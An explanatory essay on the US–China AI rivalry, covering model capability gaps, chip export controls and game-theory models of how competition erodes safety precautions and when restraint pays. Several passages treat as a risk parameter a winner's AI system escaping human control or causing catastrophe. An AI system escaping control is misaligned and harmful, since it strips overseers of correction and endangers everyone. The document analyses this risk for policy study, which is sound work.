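# The US–China AI race and how rivals come to accept restraint, from the Cuban Missile Crisis to 2026

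## The AI competition between the United States and China

The United States and China are the two leading countries in artificial intelligence (AI). They compete to build the most capable systems, sell them to the rest of the world and use them in their armed forces. The rivalry took shape in the mid-2010s and intensified in October 2022, when the US government began to restrict the sale of advanced AI chips to China. Companies build most of the systems, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in the United States and Moonshot, DeepSeek, Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent in China.

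Top leaders in both countries, including President Xi Jinping, believe that leading in AI is critical to future military and economic power, according to *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Each government can therefore answer any proposal to slow down by saying that the other side would get ahead. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made a version of this argument in November 2026, when he said that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using to break into computer systems (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

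### Terms from the study of rival states

Most of the terms used to describe this situation come from the study of navies and nuclear weapons. An arms race is a competition in which each rival builds up a capability largely because the other does, as Britain and Germany did with battleships before 1914. This can happen even if neither side wants a war. In a security dilemma, one state makes its rival less safe by protecting itself, so the rival responds in kind. For example, if one state builds a missile shield, its rival is less able to retaliate and builds more missiles.

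A state's posture is its settled stance towards a rival, shown in its forces, its declared policy and its readiness to negotiate. A government that keeps its bombers on constant alert and refuses all talks has a hostile posture. Restraint means forgoing or slowing something a state could do, either by agreement or because both sides separately choose to. The United States showed restraint in 1969, when it gave up biological weapons before any treaty required it to. Arms control is an agreement between states that remain rivals to limit weapons or dangerous technology, or to set rules for handling them. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, for example, the United States, Britain, Japan and two other powers capped their battleship fleets.

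AI fits these terms imperfectly. Unlike a battleship, which has one use, a model that writes software for a bank can also search for weaknesses in a foreign network. A country that restrains its AI therefore gives up business as well as military strength, and outsiders cannot tell from the size of a data centre what its owner uses it for.

### Models and the gap between them

A frontier model is one at or near the highest level of general capability at the time. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into a single index, finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States. On 3 December 2026 the best publicly available model was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 368 on an index kept by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, as reported by Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*

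The best-known Chinese models are open-weight, meaning that their developers publish the weights (also called parameters), the numbers a model acquires in training. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run or alter the model. The leading American companies keep the weights of their best models private. The strongest open-weight model in the world is Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot launched in October 2026. It has 3 trillion parameters, and at launch it ranked above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on one of Artificial Analysis's indexes, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026).

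Raschka expresses the difference in scores as time by counting the days since a public proprietary model first matched an open-weight model's score. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and the other 29 days passed between then and the count, so any such figure depends a good deal on the date of the count. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind, which puts China about three months ahead of the United States among open-weight models.

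Other estimates of the Chinese lag are longer. Epoch AI puts the average since 2023 at seven months, with a range of four to 14. In a separate comparison, it found an average lag of four months for open-weight models of any nationality from January to May 2026. Chris McGuire, a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, put the Chinese lag at six to eight months in a July interview, which the council published as *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*.

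Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of test. In July the American and British governments tested Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, on its ability to carry out cyberattacks. It scored 32.2 per cent, against an average of 76.2 per cent for the top American models (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). K3.1 Pro is much better at security work, so that result is out of date, but it shows that a model can come close to the frontier on general tests and still be far behind in a skill of military value. By contrast, Stanford University's AI Index for 2026 put the top American and Chinese models just 2.7 per cent apart (Caixin Global, 2026). Small differences in score can still mean a lag of months, since a shortfall of about 8 per cent amounts to three months on Raschka's figures.

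Chinese companies may also be copying American models through distillation, in which a company puts hundreds of thousands or millions of questions to a rival's model and trains its own model on the answers. The White House and the three leading American laboratories accuse Chinese companies of doing this on a massive scale, and McGuire points out that Kimi K3 often identifies itself as Anthropic's Claude. He also notes that distillation replaces only part of the training process. If the accusation is right, China's closeness to the frontier depends partly on having advanced American models to copy.

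A fair estimate of the American lead in late 2026 is three to eight months, with the lower figure based on the newest models. This estimate covers only released models, and laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. The size of the lead matters to arguments about restraint because American companies could lose most or all of it if they alone stopped for half a year. However, Chinese companies would probably slow down too if they learn partly from American models.

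### Chips and money

The American advantage is larger in compute, the processing power used to train and run AI systems. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) recounts that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after unveiling Kimi K3 in July, because demand had overwhelmed its computing capacity. Publishing the model's weights partly helped, since other organisations could then run K3 on their own machines. But McGuire told the Council on Foreign Relations that K3 needs sophisticated chips, almost all of which come from US firms. He also cited the White House's claim that Moonshot trained K3 on banned American chips in Thailand. He thinks China is becoming more reliant on US technology.

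The Chinese government is trying to reverse that. By August 2026 Chinese-made chips had cornered the country's market, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). Bessent still thinks the Chinese are "probably many years behind" in chips. Both statements can be true, because a government that limits imports can give its own manufacturers the home market before their products match foreign ones.

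Figures from Stanford's index, reported by Caixin Global, put private AI investment in the United States at $285.9 billion and total AI investment at $581.7 billion. The same index counted 50 American models and 30 Chinese ones. China led in robots and in research publications, with 41 per cent of the top papers. Private investment understates China's effort, much of which goes through the state. Even so, American investment is much larger. Rough estimates put it above $700 billion for 2026 alone, compared with about $200 billion for China over a decade.

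### Export controls

Export controls are legal limits on selling technology abroad. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced the present controls on chips for China in October 2022 and updated them a year later. According to CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*, one of their main aims is to cut off China's access to the future of AI by denying it advanced chips. The controls apply to the whole country because of what Beijing calls military-civil fusion, a strategy of making the best commercial technology available to the armed forces. CSIS argued that this strategy prevented controls from effectively targeting only the Chinese military.

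Chinese companies soon found ways around the rules. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* describes two weaknesses in the original controls. Developers could make up for weaker chips, inefficiently, by using very large numbers of them. BIS had also relied heavily on interconnect speed, the rate at which chips exchange data, and manufacturers could understate that speed or leave it adjustable after the sale. In September 2023, Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre processor made in China, well beyond the 14-to-16-nanometre level at which the controls were meant to hold Chinese manufacturing.

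The United States kept revising its export controls. In December 2024 it added 140 companies and other organizations to its list of restricted buyers, and in January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips that would have sorted countries into tiers. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

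By the summer of 2026 the US government was licensing sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China. Bessent described the H200 in November as Nvidia's second tier and the most advanced chip that China may buy. *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, a Commerce Department official, told Congress in July that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong. *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) reports that in August ByteDance and Tencent had about 10,000 each, a tenth of the 100,000 that Washington had cleared each of them to buy.

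Bessent speaks of a "paucity of orders" from the Chinese, which is at least partly the result of Beijing's limits. Moonshot's shortage of capacity suggests that Chinese companies do want the chips. But they must tell officials how many H200s they want and why, and the total might stay below 200,000, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). Beijing also wanted them to keep most of the hardware outside the mainland, so that domestic chipmakers would have room to grow. This is the security dilemma applied to trade. Washington restricts chips to protect its lead, and Beijing, having learned that the supply can stop, accepts slower progress now to build an industry that Washington cannot cut off.

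Until November 2026 Chinese companies could also get American computing power by renting it. A firm that could not legally buy a leading Nvidia processor could still pay for time on one in a data centre abroad, as TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* explains. The House of Representatives had passed a bill in January that would let BIS regulate such remote access directly, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*. The administration then acted by regulation, issuing a rule that BIS (2026) said would stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions.

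The rule took effect on 19 November, and it works through the hardware. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide for clients, sets out the main provisions:

- Anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips, anywhere in the world, needs a licence if they know that the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China.
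- "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it handles. One H200 rates at roughly 16,000, so the threshold is equal to about 750 of them.
- Data centres that already serve Chinese companies on that scale have 90 days to obtain a licence.
- Exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now need a licence too, with an exception for many American-owned buyers, because BIS sees a risk that chips sent there will end up in Chinese hands.

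The rule also formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule. It closes off the arrangement Beijing had preferred for the H200, in which Chinese companies would own or rent the chips but keep them abroad. None of this is restraint in the sense defined above, because export controls slow the rival without limiting the pace of the state that imposes them.

### Three contests called one race

"The AI race" can mean any of three contests. One is for commercial and technical leadership, which means having the highest-scoring models and selling the most chips and services worldwide. Both countries can grow richer at once in this contest, and second place is still valuable, as the demand that overwhelmed Moonshot's subscription service shows.

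The two countries also compete to use AI for military purposes. The Pentagon has used it since 2017 to identify objects in drone footage, and China's policy of military-civil fusion has a similar purpose. Here one side's gain is closer to being the other's loss, but both have an interest in avoiding accidents. Bessent distinguished this shared interest from competition after President Donald Trump and Xi agreed in November 2026 that humans should take part in military decisions that use AI, saying the agreement had "nothing to do with competition".

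The remaining contest is to be first to build superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds humans at nearly all mental work. Some people who take this prospect seriously expect that the first country to build it would gain a lasting advantage over all others, in which case a lead of three months could be decisive. Others fear that nobody could control such a system, and that both countries would lose. People disagree about whether China's government is in this contest at all. The White House has made the question harder to follow by using "super intelligence" to mean AI in general since September 2026. For example, the BIS announcement of the November rule uses "super intelligence (SI) chips and servers" to mean the ordinary processors that run today's models.

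The same chips serve all three purposes, so a measure aimed at one contest affects the others. A country might still accept limits in one and keep competing in the rest, much as the United States and the Soviet Union limited some weapons while they built others. This is why the Cuban Missile Crisis comes up so often in discussions of AI. In October 1962 the two superpowers came close to nuclear war. Within a year they had set up a direct line between their capitals and signed a treaty restricting nuclear tests, though they remained enemies. To many people, this suggests that a bad enough scare could lead Washington and Beijing to an agreement on AI.

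## How a race lowers the safety each side chooses

Washington and Beijing need an agreement on AI only if each, deciding alone, would take more risk than it wants both sides to take. Researchers use game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, to work out when rivals end up in that position. Their models leave out almost everything that distinguishes the United States from China, but are simple enough to show step by step how competition reduces safety and what strengthens or weakens the effect.

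### Leader and laggard

Much of the later work starts from the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which was published in *AI & Society* in 2016. In the model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (every precaution). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A winner that chose a safety level of 0.7 would therefore run a 30 per cent risk of disaster.

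A team values its own safe victory at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. If a rival wins safely, the team receives 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how much the team minds the rival's safe victory. At e = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster. The model does not cover enmity above 1, which would describe rivals who prefer a catastrophe to the other side's victory.

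Now suppose that there are two teams and that each knows both capabilities. The leader is ahead by a gap D and has chosen safety s. The laggard can do one of two things:

- It can accept defeat. The leader's AI is safe with probability s, and the laggard then receives 1 − e, so its expected payoff is s(1 − e).
- It can undercut the leader. To get the higher score it must choose a safety level just below s − D. It then wins, and its expected payoff is just under s − D.

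The rival gains by undercutting if s − D is greater than s(1 − e), which simplifies to es > D. The most safety the leader can choose and still stay in front is therefore D/e, or full safety if D/e is more than 1. Armstrong and colleagues reach the same formula.

Take a gap of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5. If the leader tries a safety level of 0.6, the laggard can expect 0.3 by accepting defeat and almost 0.4 by undercutting, so it undercuts. The leader has to come down to 0.4, where both options are worth 0.2 to the laggard. Other levels of enmity give very different results with the same gap:

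| Enmity (e) | Leader's safety when D = 0.2 | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0% |

The model assumes that a team without precautions is certain to cause a disaster, so these percentages illustrate a pattern and are not forecasts. The danger is greater when the race is close, because a small cut in safety is enough to change the winner, and when the rivals are hostile, because the laggard would rather gamble than lose. The risk depends only on the ratio of the gap (D) to the enmity (e), so halving the gap does as much harm as doubling the enmity. The race also leaves both teams worse off. At an enmity of 0.5, the leader's expected payoff is 0.4 and the laggard's is 0.2, compared with 1 and 0.5 if both chose full safety. As in a prisoner's dilemma, both would gain from a promise of restraint that they could rely on.

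Enmity in this model measures how bad a rival's victory would be compared with a disaster, so it falls when a government comes to fear disaster more, even if it likes its rival no better. Suppose that a laggard values victory at 1, the rival's safe victory at 0.5 and a disaster at 0, which makes e equal to 0.5. A shock, meaning a sudden event that makes leaders revise their estimate of a danger, then persuades it that a disaster would be much worse, at −1.5. The rival's victory is still 0.5 worse than its own, but the difference between victory and disaster is now 2.5, so e drops to 0.2. A leader with a gap of 0.2 can then choose full safety. A scare could therefore bring restraint without making the rivals friendlier. However, frightening only the leader would not be enough, because only the laggard's enmity enters the condition for undercutting.

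Capability and safety share a single scale, so a gap of 0.2 means that the laggard could catch up by dropping a fifth of all possible precautions. If, for illustration, dropping every precaution saved a laboratory 15 months, the American lead of three to eight months would be a gap of 0.2 to about 0.53. At an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety would be 0.4 with the shorter lead and 1, the maximum, with the longer one. The policy argument for a secure lead starts from this difference, but it depends heavily on how much time cutting corners saves and on the laggard's enmity, and nobody has measured either.

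### What the teams know, and how many there are

Armstrong and colleagues also analyzed races in which teams know less. In this version, each team's capability is a random number between 0 and a ceiling, μ. The higher the ceiling, the more the outcome depends on capability and the less on skipping precautions.

If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, all n teams choose the same safety level, s, and each wins with probability 1/n. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth se to it, so its expected gain is εse/μ. Its expected loss is ε/n, from the added risk of disaster in races it would have won anyway. The gain and loss are equal when the safety level is μ/(en), again with a maximum of 1.

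A team that knows its own capability but nobody else's chooses c/(en − e + 1), up to the same maximum. Strong teams can afford precautions and weak ones gamble. The authors' formulas for the overall risk of disaster give these results in three sample races:

| What each team knows | Two teams, e = 1, μ = 2 | Five teams, e = 1, μ = 2 | Two teams, e = 0.5, μ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, even about itself | 0% | 60% | 0% |
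| Its own capability | 33% | 67% | 56% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% | 42% |

The race is always safest when teams know no one's strength, including their own, a result that surprised the researchers. Whether it is worse for teams to know everyone's strength or only their own depends on the race. When teams know only their own, a reckless winner must be weak and all its rivals weaker still, which becomes very unlikely as the ceiling rises. When they know everyone's, the runner-up only has to be close behind for the winner to be reckless, which happens more often. With lower enmity and a low ceiling, it is worse for teams to know only their own strength, as the last column shows.

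"Racing to the Precipice" (2013) described AI research as close to the state of complete ignorance, because nobody knew how hard the problem was or which route would solve it. By late 2026 anyone could look up how the leading American and Chinese models scored on the same tests. Judged by this model alone, the race has moved away from complete ignorance, its safest condition.

More teams usually mean more risk. Going from two to five raises it in every row of the table, because each team has a smaller chance of winning safely, and so less to lose by cutting corners, and because the runner-up is likely to be closer. The exception is when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. With an enmity of 0.5 and a ceiling of 4, the risk is slightly lower with five teams than with two (4.0 per cent against 4.7), because five teams are rarely all weak.

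*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a different model. In it, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can do most mental work as well as people. If the same total is split among more firms, more of it goes to speed. Above a certain number of firms, all of them race even though each expects to be worse off when AGI arrives.

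### Luck, and what a rival's secrets are worth

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a tiny advantage decides the race. In real research, a weaker laboratory sometimes succeeds first through luck. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to that model and replaces the teams with two states.

The new quantity, m, is called decisiveness. A state whose score is ahead by k wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−mk)), where exp is the exponential function. With a lead of 0.2, a state wins 55 per cent of the time if m is 1 and 88 per cent of the time if m is 10. As m grows without limit, the state with the better score always wins, and the leader's safety returns to the smaller of 1 and D/e. As m approaches zero, the result becomes a coin toss, so neither state gains anything by reducing safety and both choose full safety.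 Between these extremes, a higher m generally makes the race more dangerous.

The earlier warning about information holds only for races in which luck plays a small part. Two states that learn each other's capabilities may find that they are far apart, in which case the laggard has little reason to gamble, or that they are nearly even, in which case both may cut their precautions sharply. When a race is very decisive, meaning that luck has little influence on who wins, the second effect is larger and openness is more dangerous than secrecy. When luck matters more, even close rivals gain less by cutting corners, and openness is safer. In the main simulation, with an enmity of 0.9, the switch comes at a decisiveness of about 6.

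The paper's example of decisiveness is the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in rival countries were still publishing important results. By 1942, the American and British governments could forecast roughly how long the work would take. Secrecy and spending rose together. The United States tested a bomb in 1945, although some of its physicists still worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere.

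Their example of dangerous secrecy is the missile race of the late 1950s. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted of producing missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States rushed to catch up. In 1961 it discovered that the Soviet Union had four intercontinental missiles to its own 40. A leading state that thinks it is behind can act as desperately as one that really is.

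This history illustrates the model more than it tests it. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose one case for each combination of openness and gap, and building a thousand missiles is a different kind of risk from skipping a safety check. In another of their variations, which fits AI better, the eventual loser's tests can also cause disasters, as could happen if both countries kept training and releasing powerful models throughout the race. Each state then gets only part of the benefit of its own care, so both take less care, and the risk rises the more the loser's conduct matters.

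### When safer technology does not help

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) shows that better safety research can make a race more dangerous.

In their model, two states compete over many rounds for a decisive military or political advantage. In each round, a state has a fixed probability of learning more about the technology. It also decides whether to deploy, and if so, whether to use the most powerful version it can build or a weaker one that it understands better. The powerful version is more likely to win but also more likely to cause a disaster that harms both states. A state that reaches the highest level of knowledge can deploy without risk, but its rival may get there first. Losing reduces a state's payoff by e and a disaster reduces it by 1, so e again stands for enmity.

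In one example, enmity is 0.3 and the laggard is one step behind. If the most powerful version carries a risk of disaster above about 20 per cent each time a state uses it, both states wait, and they deploy only the weaker version if the laggard catches up. Between about 17 and 20 per cent, the leader deploys the weaker version at once, and both would use the powerful one if they drew level. Below about 17 per cent, both immediately deploy the most powerful version they have. Cutting the risk from 21 to 16 per cent would therefore make an eventual disaster more likely, because both states would then be willing to use the most powerful version.

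This is risk compensation, the tendency to take more chances with something that has become safer. It stops once states are using the powerful version anyway, and every further safety improvement then lowers the risk. Hostile rivals reach that point sooner, so safety research helps more reliably between them than between moderate rivals. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers might sometimes wait to share safety work until it reduces the risk substantially.

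The mechanism works only if both governments know the risk fairly accurately and react to small changes in it. Nobody can say whether deploying a given frontier model carries a 16 or a 21 per cent risk of disaster, which weakens the case for withholding safety research from China or anyone else. The case is stronger where a single well-known defect holds everyone back, as with fully autonomous weapons, which major powers had refrained from fielding for fear of terrible mistakes.

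The other main result is that the risk can fall when the laggard catches up, provided enmity is high and the laggard's existing technology has a decent chance of winning. Close races are therefore not always the most dangerous. Rivals who are level can each hope to win later with a version they understand, so they are more patient. A capable laggard sees its chance slipping away and gambles on its existing technology. If it is too far behind to win even by gambling, it gives up and the risk is low.

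The later model's result differs from that of Armstrong and colleagues because both states can wait, and waiting improves what they can safely do. In the earlier model, teams choose only once, and a close rival can win by cutting safety further. China's position in late 2026, a few months behind with models good enough to compete, looks more like that of the capable laggard than the hopeless one. Whether a longer American lead would calm Beijing or make it more reckless therefore depends on how far behind China would fall and how much it fears losing.

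### A race with no finish line

The models above all end when somebody wins. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model a race with no finish line. Two firms earn profits continuously, and each can change its speed at any moment, from zero to a maximum of 1. A firm's profit grows with its own capability, at a rate α, and shrinks with its rival's, at a smaller rate β. Safety knowledge advances by itself at a steady speed, g, which is slower than the firms' maximum. There is no danger as long as the more capable firm stays within what safety knowledge can handle. If it goes further, both firms face a growing risk of a disaster that ends their profits for good. Fudenberg and Koh write about companies but think the results might also apply to the United States and China.

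Two comparisons decide the outcome. If both firms race instead of keeping pace with safety, their profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β). If one firm races while the other does so too, what it would sacrifice by slowing down alone is larger, (1 − g)α, because it would lose ground. The authors compare both amounts with the effective hazard, a single number for the rate of disaster that a racing firm faces:

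- Below the lower amount, racing is an equilibrium, meaning that neither firm gains by changing course alone, and lasting restraint is not.
- Between the two amounts, both racing and restraint are equilibria. Each firm holds back if it expects the other to respond in kind, and races if it expects the other to race regardless.
- Above the higher amount, restraint is still an equilibrium and all-out racing no longer is. A leader would gain by slowing down for a while even against a rival that never did.

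In one of their examples, α is 2, β is 1 and safety advances at half the maximum speed, which puts the boundaries at 0.5 and 1. If safety advanced at 0.9 of the maximum speed, the boundaries would fall to 0.1 and 0.2. Faster safety progress makes restraint easier in this example because a firm that keeps pace with it gives up less. The warning about risk compensation may still hold, since it concerns the safety of one dangerous product rather than the general rate of progress, but it is not a general argument against safety research.

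The middle range of hazard matters most for the effect of frightening events. In that range, two rivals can be stuck in a race even though both would do better by slowing down, as in a stag hunt, where restraint is best for a player who trusts the other to hold back. A shock that raised their estimate of the hazard from the lowest range to the middle one would make restraint possible, but they would still have to persuade each other that they had changed course. If the shock convinced them that the hazard was in the highest range, neither would have reason to race without pause, whatever the other did.

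Secrecy does the most harm in the same middle range. In the model, firms develop AI systems internally for some time before releasing them, as the leading laboratories do. A firm that breaks an understanding can then build a lead before its rival notices and responds. If the delay is long enough and the hazard never becomes too severe, restraint collapses. Fast detection also helps in *Racing to Ruin* (2026), a related model by the same two economists in which firms cannot restart after stopping. When detection is fast, a firm that keeps going after its rival stops gains only a small extra advantage before the rival's halt is discovered, so it has little reason to hold out.

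This is compatible with the finding that ignorance is safest, because the two results concern different kinds of information. In the one-shot race, a laggard that knows its rival's capability can work out exactly how much safety to give up. In a continuing relationship, a government that can see what its rival is doing can reward restraint and respond to a breach. The continuing relationship is the more realistic case for two states that will deal with each other for decades, so openness about current conduct probably does more good than harm.

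### How people behave in such a race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested the idea with human players in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. Participants played in pairs, and each repeatedly chose between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and gave a larger immediate payoff. The game lasted at least five rounds, after which each further round had a one-in-five chance of being the last. Unsafe choices raised a player's own risk of a setback if that player won or tied, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group.

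The researchers had predicted that players would be more careful when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60, and that a player's general attitude to risk would matter. The data supported neither prediction. In later, exploratory analysis, the most reliable predictor of an unsafe choice was that the opponent had just made one. This raised the odds by 80 to 90 per cent in the fullest versions of the analysis, which fits the idea that rivals hold back or race depending on what they see each other do.

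The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the title suggests. Being ahead reduced unsafe choices when both players had just played safe, but the effect was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. The setback also hurt only the player who caused it, so the experiment provides little evidence about a shared catastrophe, in which each side's recklessness also harms the other.

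### One prize, two players

Enmity is high partly because these models have a single winner and a large prize. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that even bitter rivals would not cut many corners on safety to get a slightly better fighter jet, because losing would do them little harm. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a 2026 model of two countries, makes this explicit with a variable for the size of the winner's advantage, which can range from nothing to everything.

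In the commercial contest between the United States and China, second place is still valuable, so e should be low. In a contest for superintelligence, e is close to 1 for anyone who believes that the first country to succeed would dominate the rest. That belief is open to doubt. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) cite arguments that espionage could quickly wipe out a lead and that countermeasures could protect a rival's nuclear deterrent. They also find that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. But mistaken beliefs about the prize or the rival are enough to drive a race. Albert Einstein later said that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb had he known that Germany would fail to build one.

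Treating each country as a single player is a more serious simplification. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, still takes the United States and China as the two main actors. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, describes two simultaneous races, one among a handful of companies and the other between the superpowers. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models two identical players but acknowledges that private companies and smaller states may be racing too.

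In the original model's formula, D/e, D is the distance between the best team and the second best, wherever they are. If an American laboratory's closest rival is another American laboratory, the lead over China sets the safety level only if something stops the American companies from undercutting each other on safety. Enmity (e) may be lower between two companies than between two governments, which would raise the safety level, but the smaller gap between the companies would lower it.

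Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how much this competition among companies could raise the risk of catastrophe. In the model, three laboratories choose how much of their computing power to put into making AI more capable while AI increasingly automates its own development. If they race, this period lasts 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75 per cent. Under a common rule chosen for their joint benefit, it lasts 69 months and the chance is 4.1 per cent. The comparison illustrates how racing can raise the risk but does not measure the actual danger, because the 18 months and the 75 per cent are inputs from a published scenario, and Gan set the strength of the competition to make the racing laboratories behave as that scenario describes.

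The results are still useful for comparing policies. If one laboratory alone adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow down only part of the way, and the risk falls much less than under a common rule. Requiring every laboratory to spend a quarter of its computing power on safety, without limiting speed, lowers the risk only to 53.6 per cent. If every laboratory published its findings immediately, however, all of them would slow to the common pace, since none could get ahead. Knowing only that a rival is close, without knowing how to match its work, makes getting ahead more tempting. Real open releases come late and leave much out, so publishing Chinese model weights does little to slow the laboratories.

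### Whether safety always costs speed

Every result in which a race erodes precautions depends on those precautions slowing somebody down. According to *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), rivals drive alignment (work to make AI systems do what people intend) down to the lowest workable level if it slows the growth of capability. The argument fails if alignment does not slow that growth. In *ai arms race*, a discussion of the original paper on the forum LessWrong, one reader objected that developers would need to make their systems safe in some respects for them to be effective in the real world at all.

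Competition can encourage some safety precautions. A company that sells an AI agent to banks loses customers if the agent deletes their files, and an army does not want a weapon that attacks its own side. But competition does not encourage delaying a release for several months to test for a rare failure, or withholding a powerful model because nobody understands why it behaves as it does. These measures take time, and much of their benefit goes to people outside the company or country that adopts them. A race can therefore make AI more reliable in everyday use while weakening the precautions against a catastrophe.

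## When holding back becomes the better choice

A state gives up precautions only while it expects to do better by racing. Three things could change that expectation. Racing may look so dangerous that even the likely winner would rather stop. A leader may be far enough ahead to slow down and still finish first. Or a rival may threaten to wreck any project that goes too far.

### Shared danger

Suppose that two states each choose between racing for superintelligence and holding back. Winning is worth 10 and losing 0. If both hold back, each gets 6. If both race, each has an even chance of winning and so expects 5. Any racing, by one state or by both, also brings a catastrophe with probability p, and a catastrophe leaves both states with −40 in place of whatever else they would have had. The expected payoffs to one state are then:

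| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 6 | −40p |
| Race | 10 − 50p | 5 − 45p |

If its rival holds back, a state expects 10 − 50p from racing and 6 from holding back too, so racing is the better choice when p is below 0.08. In that range the game is a prisoner's dilemma. At p = 0.05, for instance, a state that races alone expects 7.5, so each is tempted to race, but if both race, each expects only 2.75.

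Above 0.08, a state whose rival holds back does better by holding back too. But if the rival races, racing is still the better response. A state that stops alone remains exposed to the danger its rival creates and gives up its own chance of winning, which lowers its payoff by 5(1 − p). The game is now a stag hunt, in which each state's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

Let q be the probability a state assigns to its rival holding back. If the rival holds back, the state gains 50p − 4 by also holding back rather than racing. If the rival races, the state loses 5(1 − p) by holding back. Holding back is therefore the better choice when q is at least 5(1 − p)/(1 + 45p).

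| Chance of catastrophe (p) | Payoff from racing alone | Confidence needed in the rival's restraint |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 7.5 | No level is enough |
| 0.08 | 6 | 100% |
| 0.1 | 5 | 82% |
| 0.15 | 2.5 | 55% |
| 0.2 | 0 | 40% |
| 0.3 | −5 | 24% |

As the danger rises, a state needs much less trust in its rival for holding back to be the better choice. A government that thinks its rival is as likely as not to keep its word should race if the risk is 10 per cent but hold back if it is 20 per cent. Danger alone does not end the race, though, because even at a risk of 30 per cent (p = 0.3), a state that is sure its rival will race should race too.

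Other changes to the payoffs also lower the confidence needed. If joint restraint were worth 8 instead of 6, perhaps because the two states shared the benefits of safer AI, the confidence needed at p = 0.1 would fall from 82 to 60 per cent. If the catastrophe left each state with −90, the confidence needed would fall to 43 per cent.

A scare also has to frighten both governments, and each has to know that the other is frightened. Suppose an accident persuades one government that the risk is 20 per cent while the other still believes it is 5. The less worried government will race regardless of what it expects its rival to do. If the frightened government understands this, it can't count on its rival to hold back, so it will race too.

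The example assumes that a second racer adds no danger. If it does, a state may not need to trust its rival in order to hold back, as in the highest range of hazard in Fudenberg and Koh's model. If the risk is 10 per cent when one state races and more than 20 per cent when both do, holding back is the best choice whatever the rival does. Two independent projects, each with a 10 per cent risk, have a combined risk of 19 per cent, just below that threshold.

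### The case for a moratorium

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* models the same choice more fully. Two countries can either pause and take every precaution, or race and accept a 15 per cent risk that the winner's system escapes control. That figure is based on surveys in which 38 to 51 per cent of AI researchers saw at least a 10 per cent chance of a disaster on this scale. A safe victory is worth 1, and C is the harm from losing control, measured in the same units. Racing gives a country an extra 0.15 of effective capability, but luck also affects who wins.

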